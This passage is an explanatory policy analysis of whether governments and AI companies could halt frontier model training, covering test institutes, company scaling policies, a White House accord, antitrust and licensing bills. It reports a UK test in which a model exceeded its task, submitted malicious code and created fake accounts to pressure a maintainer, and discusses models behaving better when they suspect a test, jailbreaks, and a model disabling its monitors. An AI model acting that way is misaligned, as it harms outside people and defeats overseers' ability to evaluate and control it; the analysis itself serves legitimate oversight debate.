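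The order put the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) in charge of a second set of tests, which are classified and cover cyber capabilities. CISA has lost a third of its staff, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The order also let the head of the NSA decide when developers and researchers may see the assessments. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration finished a voluntary framework for testing in August but had not released it by 10 September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in the autumn the administration declined to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them. So if the framework sets a level of danger at which someone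 must act, people outside the government cannot check what that level is.

CAISI's independence has also weakened. The White House removed its new director, Collin Burns, after four days in April, partly because he had worked at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned within months. By November the office had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and still no permanent head. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to suit the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre attention and money.

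A president can use a secret test result to justify a halt. But for the halt to survive lawsuits and elections, legislators, judges and other governments need to see evidence. If only the White House has the results, it can also ignore a bad one without anyone else knowing.

### What the British institute adds

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government founded in 2023, shows what a stronger testing office can do. It has more than three times CAISI's staff and about eight times its funding, or almost six times counting a temporary loan that CAISI received. AISI studied more than 30 frontier systems in roughly its first two years, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 listed several weaknesses that AISI had found and none from CAISI. AISI's chief technology officer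 also advises the prime minister.

Even so, AISI has no direct regulatory power. According to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*, AISI shares its findings with national security bodies and with developers, who use them to strengthen safeguards. The government says the report on AISI's tests isn't meant to recommend policy.

In July 2026, UK AISI tested whether Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access, and its cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK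 AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) calls this a serious incident, although it caused no real-world harm.

AISI published an incident report in August, made its test environments more secure, and in October released an investigation alongside Anthropic's own. AISI was more candid than CAISI could be in its publications by then, and the public learned something important about a leading model. But AISI could not order Anthropic to stop using Mythos 5 or training its successor. American officials had shut down the same model worldwide in June over what was apparently a narrow jailbreak, which was arguably less alarming than the British evidence.

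### Does testing prepare the ground for a halt?

Winter and Bullock's argument for preparing early also applies to testing. An office that tests models trains staff who understand them, gets access to systems that outsiders can't see, and collects evidence for a later law.

Much of this is right. CAISI employs some of the best technical people in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Its access to unreleased models is also valuable, because a company may use a model internally for months before selling it, and officials who know only the models on sale will be out of date.

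But officials usually learn from this access what a company has already built, and to halt development they also need to know what it is training now. CAISI's staff are also vulnerable, as the dismissal of Burns shows. In 2026, Anthropic's announcement of what Mythos could do and the confused official response created at least as much pressure for new laws as any government test did. Bullock himself told Transformer that nothing may happen for a while and that a scare could then produce sudden interest in "beefing up CAISI".

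In June the House Science Committee took up the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would write CAISI's role into law, raise its funding to $20 million and commission a study of whether it needs more authority. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan drafted a broader bill that would authorise $100 million. Writing CAISI into law would make it harder for a president to abolish it or leave it with nothing to do, which would make a halt somewhat more feasible. Bullock expects the smaller bill to help CAISI do its current work a little better. Neither bill would by itself let CAISI's staff refuse permission for a training run.

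### Or does a passed test protect the developer?

Critics worry that testing gives false reassurance. Hartzog, Richards and colleagues, in *Against AI Half Measures*, include audits, assessments and certifications among policies that can offer only "a veneer of accountability". They accept that such tools are a necessary start, but argue that companies turned similar checks in privacy law into a box-ticking exercise that protected business models based on surveillance. They also answer a question that another Commerce Department agency asked in 2023, saying that accountability practices can't have a meaningful effect without legal standards and enforceable risk thresholds.

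Government tests have so far given companies little of the protection from criticism or official action that an endorsement should provide. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's model days after CAISI tested it, and public anxiety about AI grew through 2026 although every major American developer was taking part in the tests. AISI's findings have given critics material, since they include specific failures by named models.

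That could change as the tests become more established. Ronald Lewis of the security company Black Duck told SecureWorld that taking part "signals responsibility and cooperation with government", and Ram Varadarajan, who runs the cybersecurity firm Acalvio, expected national security clearances to matter as much to a developer's value as its computing power. OpenAI has asked for a stronger CAISI. It may sincerely want better oversight, but it also risks little by supporting tests that can bring it praise and cannot stop it.

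The reasons politicians give for testing are better evidence of entrenchment. The Commerce Department made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again because its research helps American developers compete and helps businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The five Democratic senators wanted clear rules partly so that customers would not abandon American models for fear of sudden shutdowns. These are respectable aims, but legislators who fund testing to build confidence in American AI may resist if the testers recommend stopping it. Some members of Congress see a conflict between CAISI's testing and the Commerce Department's purpose of promoting economic growth, and have discussed moving CAISI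 to another department.

Testing can also shift the burden of proof. If development continues unless a tester finds something, then a test that finds nothing counts as permission, however small the test was. AISI saw unsanctioned behaviour in nine of 43 runs, or about 21 per cent. At that rate, a tester who did only ten independent runs would have had roughly a one in ten chance of seeing none. For behaviour that appears once in 500 runs, the chance of missing it in all 43 would be

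(1 − 1/500)⁴³ ≈ 0.92.

A critic who thinks the model is dangerous would then have to prove it, usually without access to the version that the government tested. A clean result is even weaker evidence of safety if the model suspects a test, because it may behave better than usual and pass despite being dangerous. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs, in 43 per cent of the transcripts from its own automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, that the model was internally treating the situation as a test and letting that influence a choice. It also criticises Anthropic for publishing almost no estimate of how much the model's behaviour changes as a result.

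A test also gives developers something to aim at. AISI's testers once needed minutes to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past a model's safety rules. For a later generation of models they needed several hours, about 40 times as long. Much of this is probably real progress, because a person with bad intentions would also need longer. But jailbreak tests measure protection against customers. The developer's own engineers can use the model without those safeguards, and a thief might be able to as well. If regulators asked only about jailbreaks, a company could do better on the test every year while the underlying model became more dangerous, and the better scores would make each release easier to defend.

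Based on the record so far, testing has modestly increased the ability to halt frontier development, mostly by adding knowledge, and more in Britain than in the United States. There is less evidence that testing makes development harder to halt, and that evidence mainly concerns what the sponsors of testing hope to gain from it.

### Turning a test into a brake

Companies now send their models to testers partly because a bad result has few consequences for them. If a bad result could stop a training run, a sensible company might send a weaker version, or send nothing. So a legislature that attached consequences to the tests would also have to require companies to give testers access to their models. That requirement would have to cover models in training and models that companies use only internally, because a test just before release comes too late to affect how the company built the model.

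The threshold would have to be public and fixed before the test. It should refer to what the model can do or has done, such as carrying out most of an AI research project without help, since a threshold based on jailbreaks alone would catch every model. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated, and often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the situation is a simulation. Without that rule, a developer could dismiss almost any alarming result as a product of the test.

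A named official would then have to order a stop within a set number of days or publish the reasons for not doing so. The duty matters because an official who was only allowed to act would hear from the company, its investors and its customers in government, who all have reasons to want the stop delayed. The testers would need a director whom the White House could not quickly dismiss, funding that did not depend on the companies' goodwill, and the right to publish their findings with secrets removed.

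Developers would also reasonably want protection from false alarms, since a mistaken halt would be expensive and might help a foreign rival. A quick appeal to independent experts would give them some protection, provided that training stayed paused during the appeal. The law would also have to state which further tests would allow the company to resume training.

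## Can companies' own promises to pause be relied on?

Since 2023, companies have set their own danger thresholds in published policies called safety frameworks. In the early frameworks, they also promised to pause training if it outpaced their precautions.

### A pause with a trigger

A developer using such a framework first names a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to give real help with building a biological weapon. It then names the safeguards a model with that capability would need, and promises to stop if a model gets close to the capability before the safeguards are ready.

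Anthropic (2023) made an early promise to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy, with advice from ARC Evals, which later became the non-profit evaluator METR. The policy sorted models into levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels American laboratories use for dangerous germs, and put Claude 2 at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it succeeded at half of a set of tasks meant to show early signs that it could copy itself and survive without human help. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to be secure enough that criminals were unlikely to steal it. Before anyone used the model, expert testers had to try hard to get dangerous help from it and fail. Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling" if training got ahead of these measures.

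Anthropic planned to test a model each time its effective compute, which counts better training methods as well as more chips, had grown fourfold. It aimed to set the alarm at about one-sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous. A model that narrowly avoided the alarm at one test could therefore grow fourfold by the next and still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the danger level. If the alarm went off and the safeguards were missing, Anthropic would pause training and check whether the alarm was false. If it was real, training would stay paused until the safeguards were in place. If the model had already passed the danger level, executives would lock up its weights (the numbers that make up the model) and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

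People who preferred such promises to an immediate ban had mostly practical reasons. Safety researchers would have more capable models to study by the time the pause came. Few people could object to a rule against building systems that tests had shown to be very dangerous, and companies didn't have to give up anything they were already doing. Governments could also turn company practices into law once companies had tried them. That last hope was reasonable, because GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* says companies' safety frameworks provided a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

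Critics at the time objected that the frameworks let a company keep building larger models, and call this responsible, until a test raised an alarm. Anthropic wrote that its goal was "not to prohibit development of these models" but to make their use safe. It also wrote the tests, ran them and decided what the results meant. If it judged a test too sensitive, it could design a new one, update the policy and continue training. Good scientists do correct bad tests, but the people correcting these tests had billions of dollars at stake. Anthropic's board could approve changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to help govern the company.

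### How the promises changed

Anthropic loosened the policy in small steps at first. In October 2024 it replaced tests specified in advance with a general requirement to argue that a model was far enough from danger, and it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Some of these changes were sensible, since nobody in 2023 knew how to test for dangers that did not yet exist. The central promise remained, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

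The company gave that up in February 2026, when it completely rewrote the policy as version 3.0. Its explanation, which remains in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, is that if one developer pauses while others continue with weak protections, the most careless companies set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It writes of the industry recommendations, which are more demanding, that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

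Anthropic still promises to delay development in two cases, both of which depend on its competitors. In the first, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. In other cases it "would strongly consider pausing".

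In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal account of the rewrite published the day the new policy came out, argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had always warned that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. But the 2023 warning was much narrower. It covered only an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and Anthropic would have loosened its rules only in consultation with governments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complains that the company broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

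Competitors do limit what a company can achieve by pausing alone, because its pause, like a single country's, delays the frontier only until a rival catches up. If the leader is six months ahead and stops for two years, the most advanced model arrives only about six months late. But any developer can use this argument to justify continuing, and none will pause if they all wait for proof that the others will stop.

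OpenAI and Google DeepMind added provisions about competitors to their frameworks before Anthropic rewrote its own. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, barred the company from developing a model further if its risk remained critical after safeguards. In the April 2025 version, OpenAI still promised to halt development at the critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. But it could now lower its requirements if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable protection, provided that it announced the change and stayed more careful than the rival. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of May 2024, if a model reached a warning level before safeguards were ready, the company would put development or deployment on hold or take other steps, such as more precise tests. In February 2025, it presented its safeguards as recommendations for the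 whole industry and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on what others did.

### What happened when Anthropic met its threshold

In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had met one of its most important thresholds, the one for AI that automates AI research. Under the July policy, the threshold can be met in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The second is that the company observes, or expects, AI capabilities improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the difference and further acceleration likely. At twice the speed, two years' progress happens in one, so if effective compute normally grew 9-fold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

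*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner 2026) traces the announcement through Anthropic's filings for its public share offering. On 2 November the company warned investors that it might imminently meet the threshold, and admitted that it had previously failed to notice such accelerations until after they happened. On 9 November it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it declared the threshold met, based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The two statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns where the research is heading.

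Outsiders could see some of the evidence. METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's private figures. It thought Anthropic might plausibly have crossed the line by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. METR's earlier *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR could publish its disagreement but could not change the decision. Anthropic also redacted forecasts for future models, so the public cannot check the basis on which the company declared the threshold met.

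Meeting the threshold did not by itself oblige Anthropic to stop. At that point, its plan calls for ambitious research into protecting models from theft, logs of all critical AI development that AI systems search for suspicious behaviour, systematic checks of Claude's tendencies, and better internal attempts to break its safeguards. Anthropic must report on all of this, subject to outside review. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic
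completed the goal for internal attacks on its safeguards early, on 6 October. Under the 2023 policy, meeting a comparable threshold would probably have paused training until Anthropic had defined and installed the next level of safeguards. In the November filing, the company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

Then, on 30 November, Anthropic did slow down. It delayed pre-training (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reported that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up.

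Anthropic's delay goes further than a strict sceptic of company promises would have predicted, and it affects training as well as sales. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), presents the company's steps as a voluntary start on legislation he wants, which would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Anthropic chose the delay and can decide when to end it. A delay in pre-training also need not slow research done with existing models.

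A longer pause would cost far more. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing power and had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. This comparison somewhat overstates the difficulty, because revenue is growing and Anthropic could use the chips to serve customers while training stopped. The 2023 policy promised that business partners would keep their access to existing models during a pause. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

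Anthropic's statements to investors may be a bigger obstacle. As Mowshowitz reads the filing, Anthropic's business plan centers on AI that helps build better AI, and the company warns that it will lose to its rivals without such AI. People who buy shares on that basis will have reason to object to a long pause. Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control through a special class of share, so they could probably resist that pressure. The promise therefore depends heavily on a few people. This may reassure outsiders who trust the founders, but it gives outsiders no power if the founders change their minds.

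### The White House Accord

Six companies made a joint promise on 29 September 2026, when their leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The two-page document asks companies that train and deploy frontier models to set up four layers of control:

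1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, and keep it from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above and makes sure the company corrects the faults.

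Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) gives 31 December as the deadline for hiring the outside auditors. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord leaves open whether the measures will later become law, but creates no legal duty now. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

The parts of the accord that are useful for halting development are the monitoring during training and the outside auditor. An auditor who works inside a company before a model is finished could learn things that government testers, who mostly see completed models, do not. But the accord sets no level of danger at which training must stop, so a company could follow the whole procedure and never pause. For example, if an auditor discovers that a half-trained model can disable the software that monitors it, the auditor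 reports this to the board committee. The committee asks managers to fix the problem, and they can decide to do so while training continues.

The accord also gives its sponsors an argument against legislation. Trump had resisted calls for new safety rules, and he can now point to audits and board committees that the companies accepted without being forced. That would be a fair argument if the auditors were independent and the companies acted on the auditors' findings. To check this, legislators will need access to the audit results, which a voluntary accord does not guarantee them.

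### Can competitors legally stop together?

If a company that pauses alone would mostly just let a rival take the lead, companies might do better to pause together. In the United States, that could break antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts usually condemn agreements between competitors to produce less, whatever their motives. Safety is a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that bidding would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that justification.

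On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers filed an antitrust suit against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. The subscribers may struggle to prove this. Companies that act alike have not necessarily agreed to do so, and American law largely protects businesses that jointly ask the government for new rules. But antitrust plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, so a company's lawyers have reason to worry about a meeting on training schedules. The president's signature on the accord wouldn't necessarily protect such a meeting. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval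 of oil companies' scheme did not give the companies immunity.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to cover safety talks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied in effect that safety work didn't have to wait for one. Both can be right, because the antitrust risk depends on the kind of cooperation. Companies can probably share a method for detecting stolen models without much legal risk, but an agreement not to train larger models for a year is much harder to defend.

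Most of the antitrust experts who responded to the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, for its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would tell companies which kinds of cooperation the agencies do not intend to challenge. It would help with ordinary safety talks without creating a broad exemption that companies could stretch to cover agreements on prices or customers. But guidance does not stop subscribers from suing, so it would protect a joint pause much less than a waiver written into law.

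An antitrust waiver could easily protect a cartel. If the three leading developers agreed to train no larger models for a year, they would save billions of dollars on chips and could keep selling their current models without worrying that a better one would appear. They might also persuade the government to set a size limit that kept smaller firms from catching up. This could all happen even if the pause made the world safer. The agreement might also collapse, as cartels often do, because each member would gain by training in secret while the others waited.

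To make it easier to halt development, an antitrust waiver would need to be narrow and supervised. An agency could approve a published agreement that limited training and did not cover prices, allow any developer to join, and send inspectors to check the members' data centres. The approval would expire unless the agency renewed it. Most importantly, the agency would need the power to keep the pause in force after the companies wanted to end it, and to extend it to developers that had never agreed. Otherwise, the waiver would remove an obstacle to stopping but leave the decision with the companies. An agency with that power would be close to being able to order a halt itself, and companies obeying such an order would not need an antitrust waiver.

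## Does licensing create a power to refuse, or a route to approval?

Congress could give an agency the power to stop frontier training by passing a licensing law, which would make the training illegal until the agency permits it. Most laws instead allow an activity until an official finds grounds to stop it. Under licensing, the company has to supply the evidence, and it loses money while it waits, so it has good reason to answer questions promptly. The agency could in principle impose a halt by refusing every application.

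Agencies that issue licences usually grant them, though. Their staff spend much of their time helping applicants meet the rules, and a company with a licence can tell customers and courts that the government has approved its product. Companies sometimes ask for licensing themselves. OpenAI advocated it for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether it wanted oversight, protection from smaller rivals, or both.

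### Licences to train, to use and to release

Suppose a company plans to spend $2 billion training a model. The law could require a licence before training starts, before the company's own staff use the finished model, or before customers get it.

A training licence lets officials block a model before it exists, when nobody can steal it or use it for research and the company has not yet spent most of the money. But officials have no model to test, so they have to judge from the previous model's results, the planned amount of compute and the company's security. They will sometimes refuse a harmless model or permit a dangerous one.

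Requiring a licence for internal use lets officials test a model before it can help build its successor. The requirement is hard to enforce because an engineer who asks a model to write code leaves no trace outside the company. Officials would need the company's logs or inspectors in the building, and would have to define where testing ends and use begins. A release licence is the easiest to enforce because the public will notice a new product, but the company already has the model by then.

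Refusing a licence also gets harder once a company has spent heavily on a project. In *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union of Electrical Workers* (1961), unions asked the US Supreme Court to cancel a permit for an experimental reactor near Detroit. The Atomic Energy Commission had let construction start before deciding whether the reactor would be safe to run. Most of the justices accepted this because the commission could still refuse an operating licence. Justice William Douglas dissented, writing that once a company had spent millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant", and that no agency wants to be the architect of a white elephant. The commission later let the reactor run, and some of its fuel melted in 1966. An agency that first sees a model when the company asks to sell it, after spending $2 billion on development, would be in much the same position as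 the commission.

### How Washington began to approve releases

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) noted. A review could last up to 30 days. The order stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

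Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that removed Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 from public access. It lifted the controls after 18 days, and it is unclear what, if anything, Anthropic had to change.

No public evidence suggests that the controls interrupted training. Anthropic had Claude Mythos 5.2 ready by November and voluntarily delayed pre-training later that month.

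On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, without waiting for a government order. It had shared the partners' names with the government, and it said openly that the government had asked for the limited release. Sam Altman called the restriction "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. In early August, officials reportedly finished the framework for the voluntary reviews and declined to publish it.

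Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes these steps and argues that together they amount to licensing, though no single one does. The label fits the release of leading models quite well. A company could still legally launch one without asking, but after June it had seen what might follow. No earlier stage of development was licensed in this sense, and OpenAI's engineers could use GPT-5.6 throughout the 12 days the public waited for it.

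The centre, a left-leaning think tank, objects mainly to the president holding this power alone and in secret. It warns that officials could treat the Republican National Committee as a "trusted partner" and give it a new model before an election, but deny the same access to the Democratic National Committee. A president could hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. He could also secretly demand changes to a model's answers about politics as a condition of release. The centre gives no evidence that any of this has happened, but cites the administration's record, including its attempt to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute over a defence contract.

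It also says the president acted without explicit authority from Congress. Congress has not explicitly authorized a licensing system, but the June controls did rest on a statute, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. However, Congress wrote the act for other purposes and exempted most decisions under it from the usual procedure for challenging an agency in court. A company can still raise constitutional objections, but these are harder to win. This arrangement suits officials who want to act within hours, whatever their reasons.

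The centre accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and suggests that Congress may need to give the president a clear, temporary power to restrict models. The government would have to disclose each restriction, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to override the president. These safeguards would apply to both open and commercial models, whatever legal authority the president used.

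Disclosure and court review probably would not weaken a halt, at least after the first few weeks, because the next president would find it harder to dismiss an order as a favour or a grudge once a court had upheld it. A congressional override needs more careful design. Since *INS v. Chadha* (1983), Congress has been unable to cancel an executive decision without passing a law that the president can veto. Congress could avoid this problem by making each restriction expire unless it votes to renew it, but then the halt would end if Congress did nothing.

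### What the three bills would let officials block

Congress had considered firmer powers before. A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have required the largest developers to submit models to the Energy Department for testing before sale, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were drafting a power to block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A coalition of advocacy groups then asked Senate leaders, in a letter published by ARI (2026), for binding government standards and independent examination of models before companies deployed them "both internally and externally". Two weeks after Stan's report, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had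 stalled.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious bills that existed by early December. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, and Trahan has since revised it without Obernolte formally signing on. The July text (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Large developers would have to write safety frameworks, follow them and pay for a yearly independent audit. Private bodies licensed by the government would assess whether the very largest developers' precautions were adequate.

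So FRONTIER licenses the inspectors but leaves companies free to develop models. A developer's framework has to explain how the company decides whether to release a model or use it internally, but the company still makes both decisions. In *Broad Coalition Lauds Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation praises the bill for building audits and disclosure "rather than micromanaging model development". Charlie Bullock called it by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, but added that passing it seemed "a pretty heavy lift".

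FRONTIER's power to refuse is for emergencies. According to PolicyRisk, the Commerce Secretary could suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, and violating an order could bring fines of up to $10 million and up to ten years in prison. Anthropic took in $10 million about every 80 minutes in the third quarter of 2026, so the prison term would presumably deter its executives more than the fine. The July text counts a risk as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property, through a short list of causes such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. To be imminent, the risk must be "present or impending". A half-trained model in a guarded data centre will seldom meet that test, even if officials have good reason to fear that it will be dangerous once trained.

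The definitions leave other gaps. The duties on large developers apply only to firms with revenue above $50 million over three years and at least $1 billion in AI spending. A laboratory that sold nothing and used its model only for its own research could spend any amount without being covered, unless an affiliate had the revenue. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, so the military could continue its own projects.

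Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, dated 3 December by Targeted News Service, is a true licensing bill because a company would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would carry out the checks. Hashim and colleagues say the bill would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. That would remove some of the secrecy, since Congress would have set the rules in public. It would also fix the decision at the point of release, after the company had paid the full cost of training.

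Of the three, the SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would intervene earliest in development. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The bill would also make developers liable for some of what their models do. It is so far the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, and Targeted News Service dates the draft text to 2 December.

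SAFE would let CAISI control the pace of development as well. CAISI could require companies to specify and keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. It could also require them to maintain a specified level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. A limit on inputs might, for example, bar a company from training a model with more than four times the compute of its last one within a year. Officials could check compliance from chip records. A limit on capabilities would address what people fear more directly, but someone would have to choose how to measure capabilities, and companies would keep disputing the choice.

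If CAISI set the permitted growth at zero, the clause would become a halt on more capable models. That halt might not survive in court. The clause has companies specify the bounds, so the outcome would depend heavily on whether CAISI can reject bounds it finds too generous. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court also held that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic importance, which would surely include stopping the industry that the stock market currently depends on. Sponsors who want the clause to cover a halt would be wise to say so in its text.

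SAFE has a large timing problem. The secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power as targeted at models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Until the other measures started, officials could stop a model that was about to hurt people but could not slow the research that led to it. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, it would grow 27-fold in those 18 months, or 729-fold if AI doubles the speed of progress. Agencies need time to hire people and write rules, but Congress could introduce a simple compute limit much sooner and leave the harder standards for later.

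### Europe's power to recall a model

The European Union already has such a law, the AI Act, which lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict its availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under the Act's timetable, these powers began to apply on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

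A provider that ignores what the Act calls a "request" risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that earned Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in every quarter, 3 per cent would be about $2 billion. The Commission can demand documents and access to the model for its own tests, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce a fine. A European order would therefore come with reasons and the possibility of court review, neither of which Anthropic had in June.

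Under the EU AI Act, a company can put a model on sale without advance permission unless the Commission intervenes. The Act does not cover research, testing or development before a model reaches the market. It does help officials learn about training runs while they are under way, because a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed 10²⁵ operations, and companies usually know how much compute a run will use before it finishes. But a provider that disliked the Commission's conditions could keep its model out of Europe and go on developing it in California. The Commission could not forbid this, though it could make it expensive because Europe is a big market.

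| | What needs permission | Who tests | Power to stop a model | Does it reach training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US practice since June 2026 | Nothing by law, release of leading models in effect | Government, by agreement with the companies | Export controls and informal requests | No |
| FRONTIER | Nothing | Private bodies with a government licence | Emergency suspension | Perhaps in an emergency |
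| MONITOR | Release | Independent bodies | Refusal of approval | Not through the release licence |
| SAFE | Deployment, through government standards | Government staff inside companies | Blocked release and emergency orders | Yes, through limits on growth |
| EU AI Act | Nothing | European Commission | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | No |

### Does a licence protect the company that holds it?

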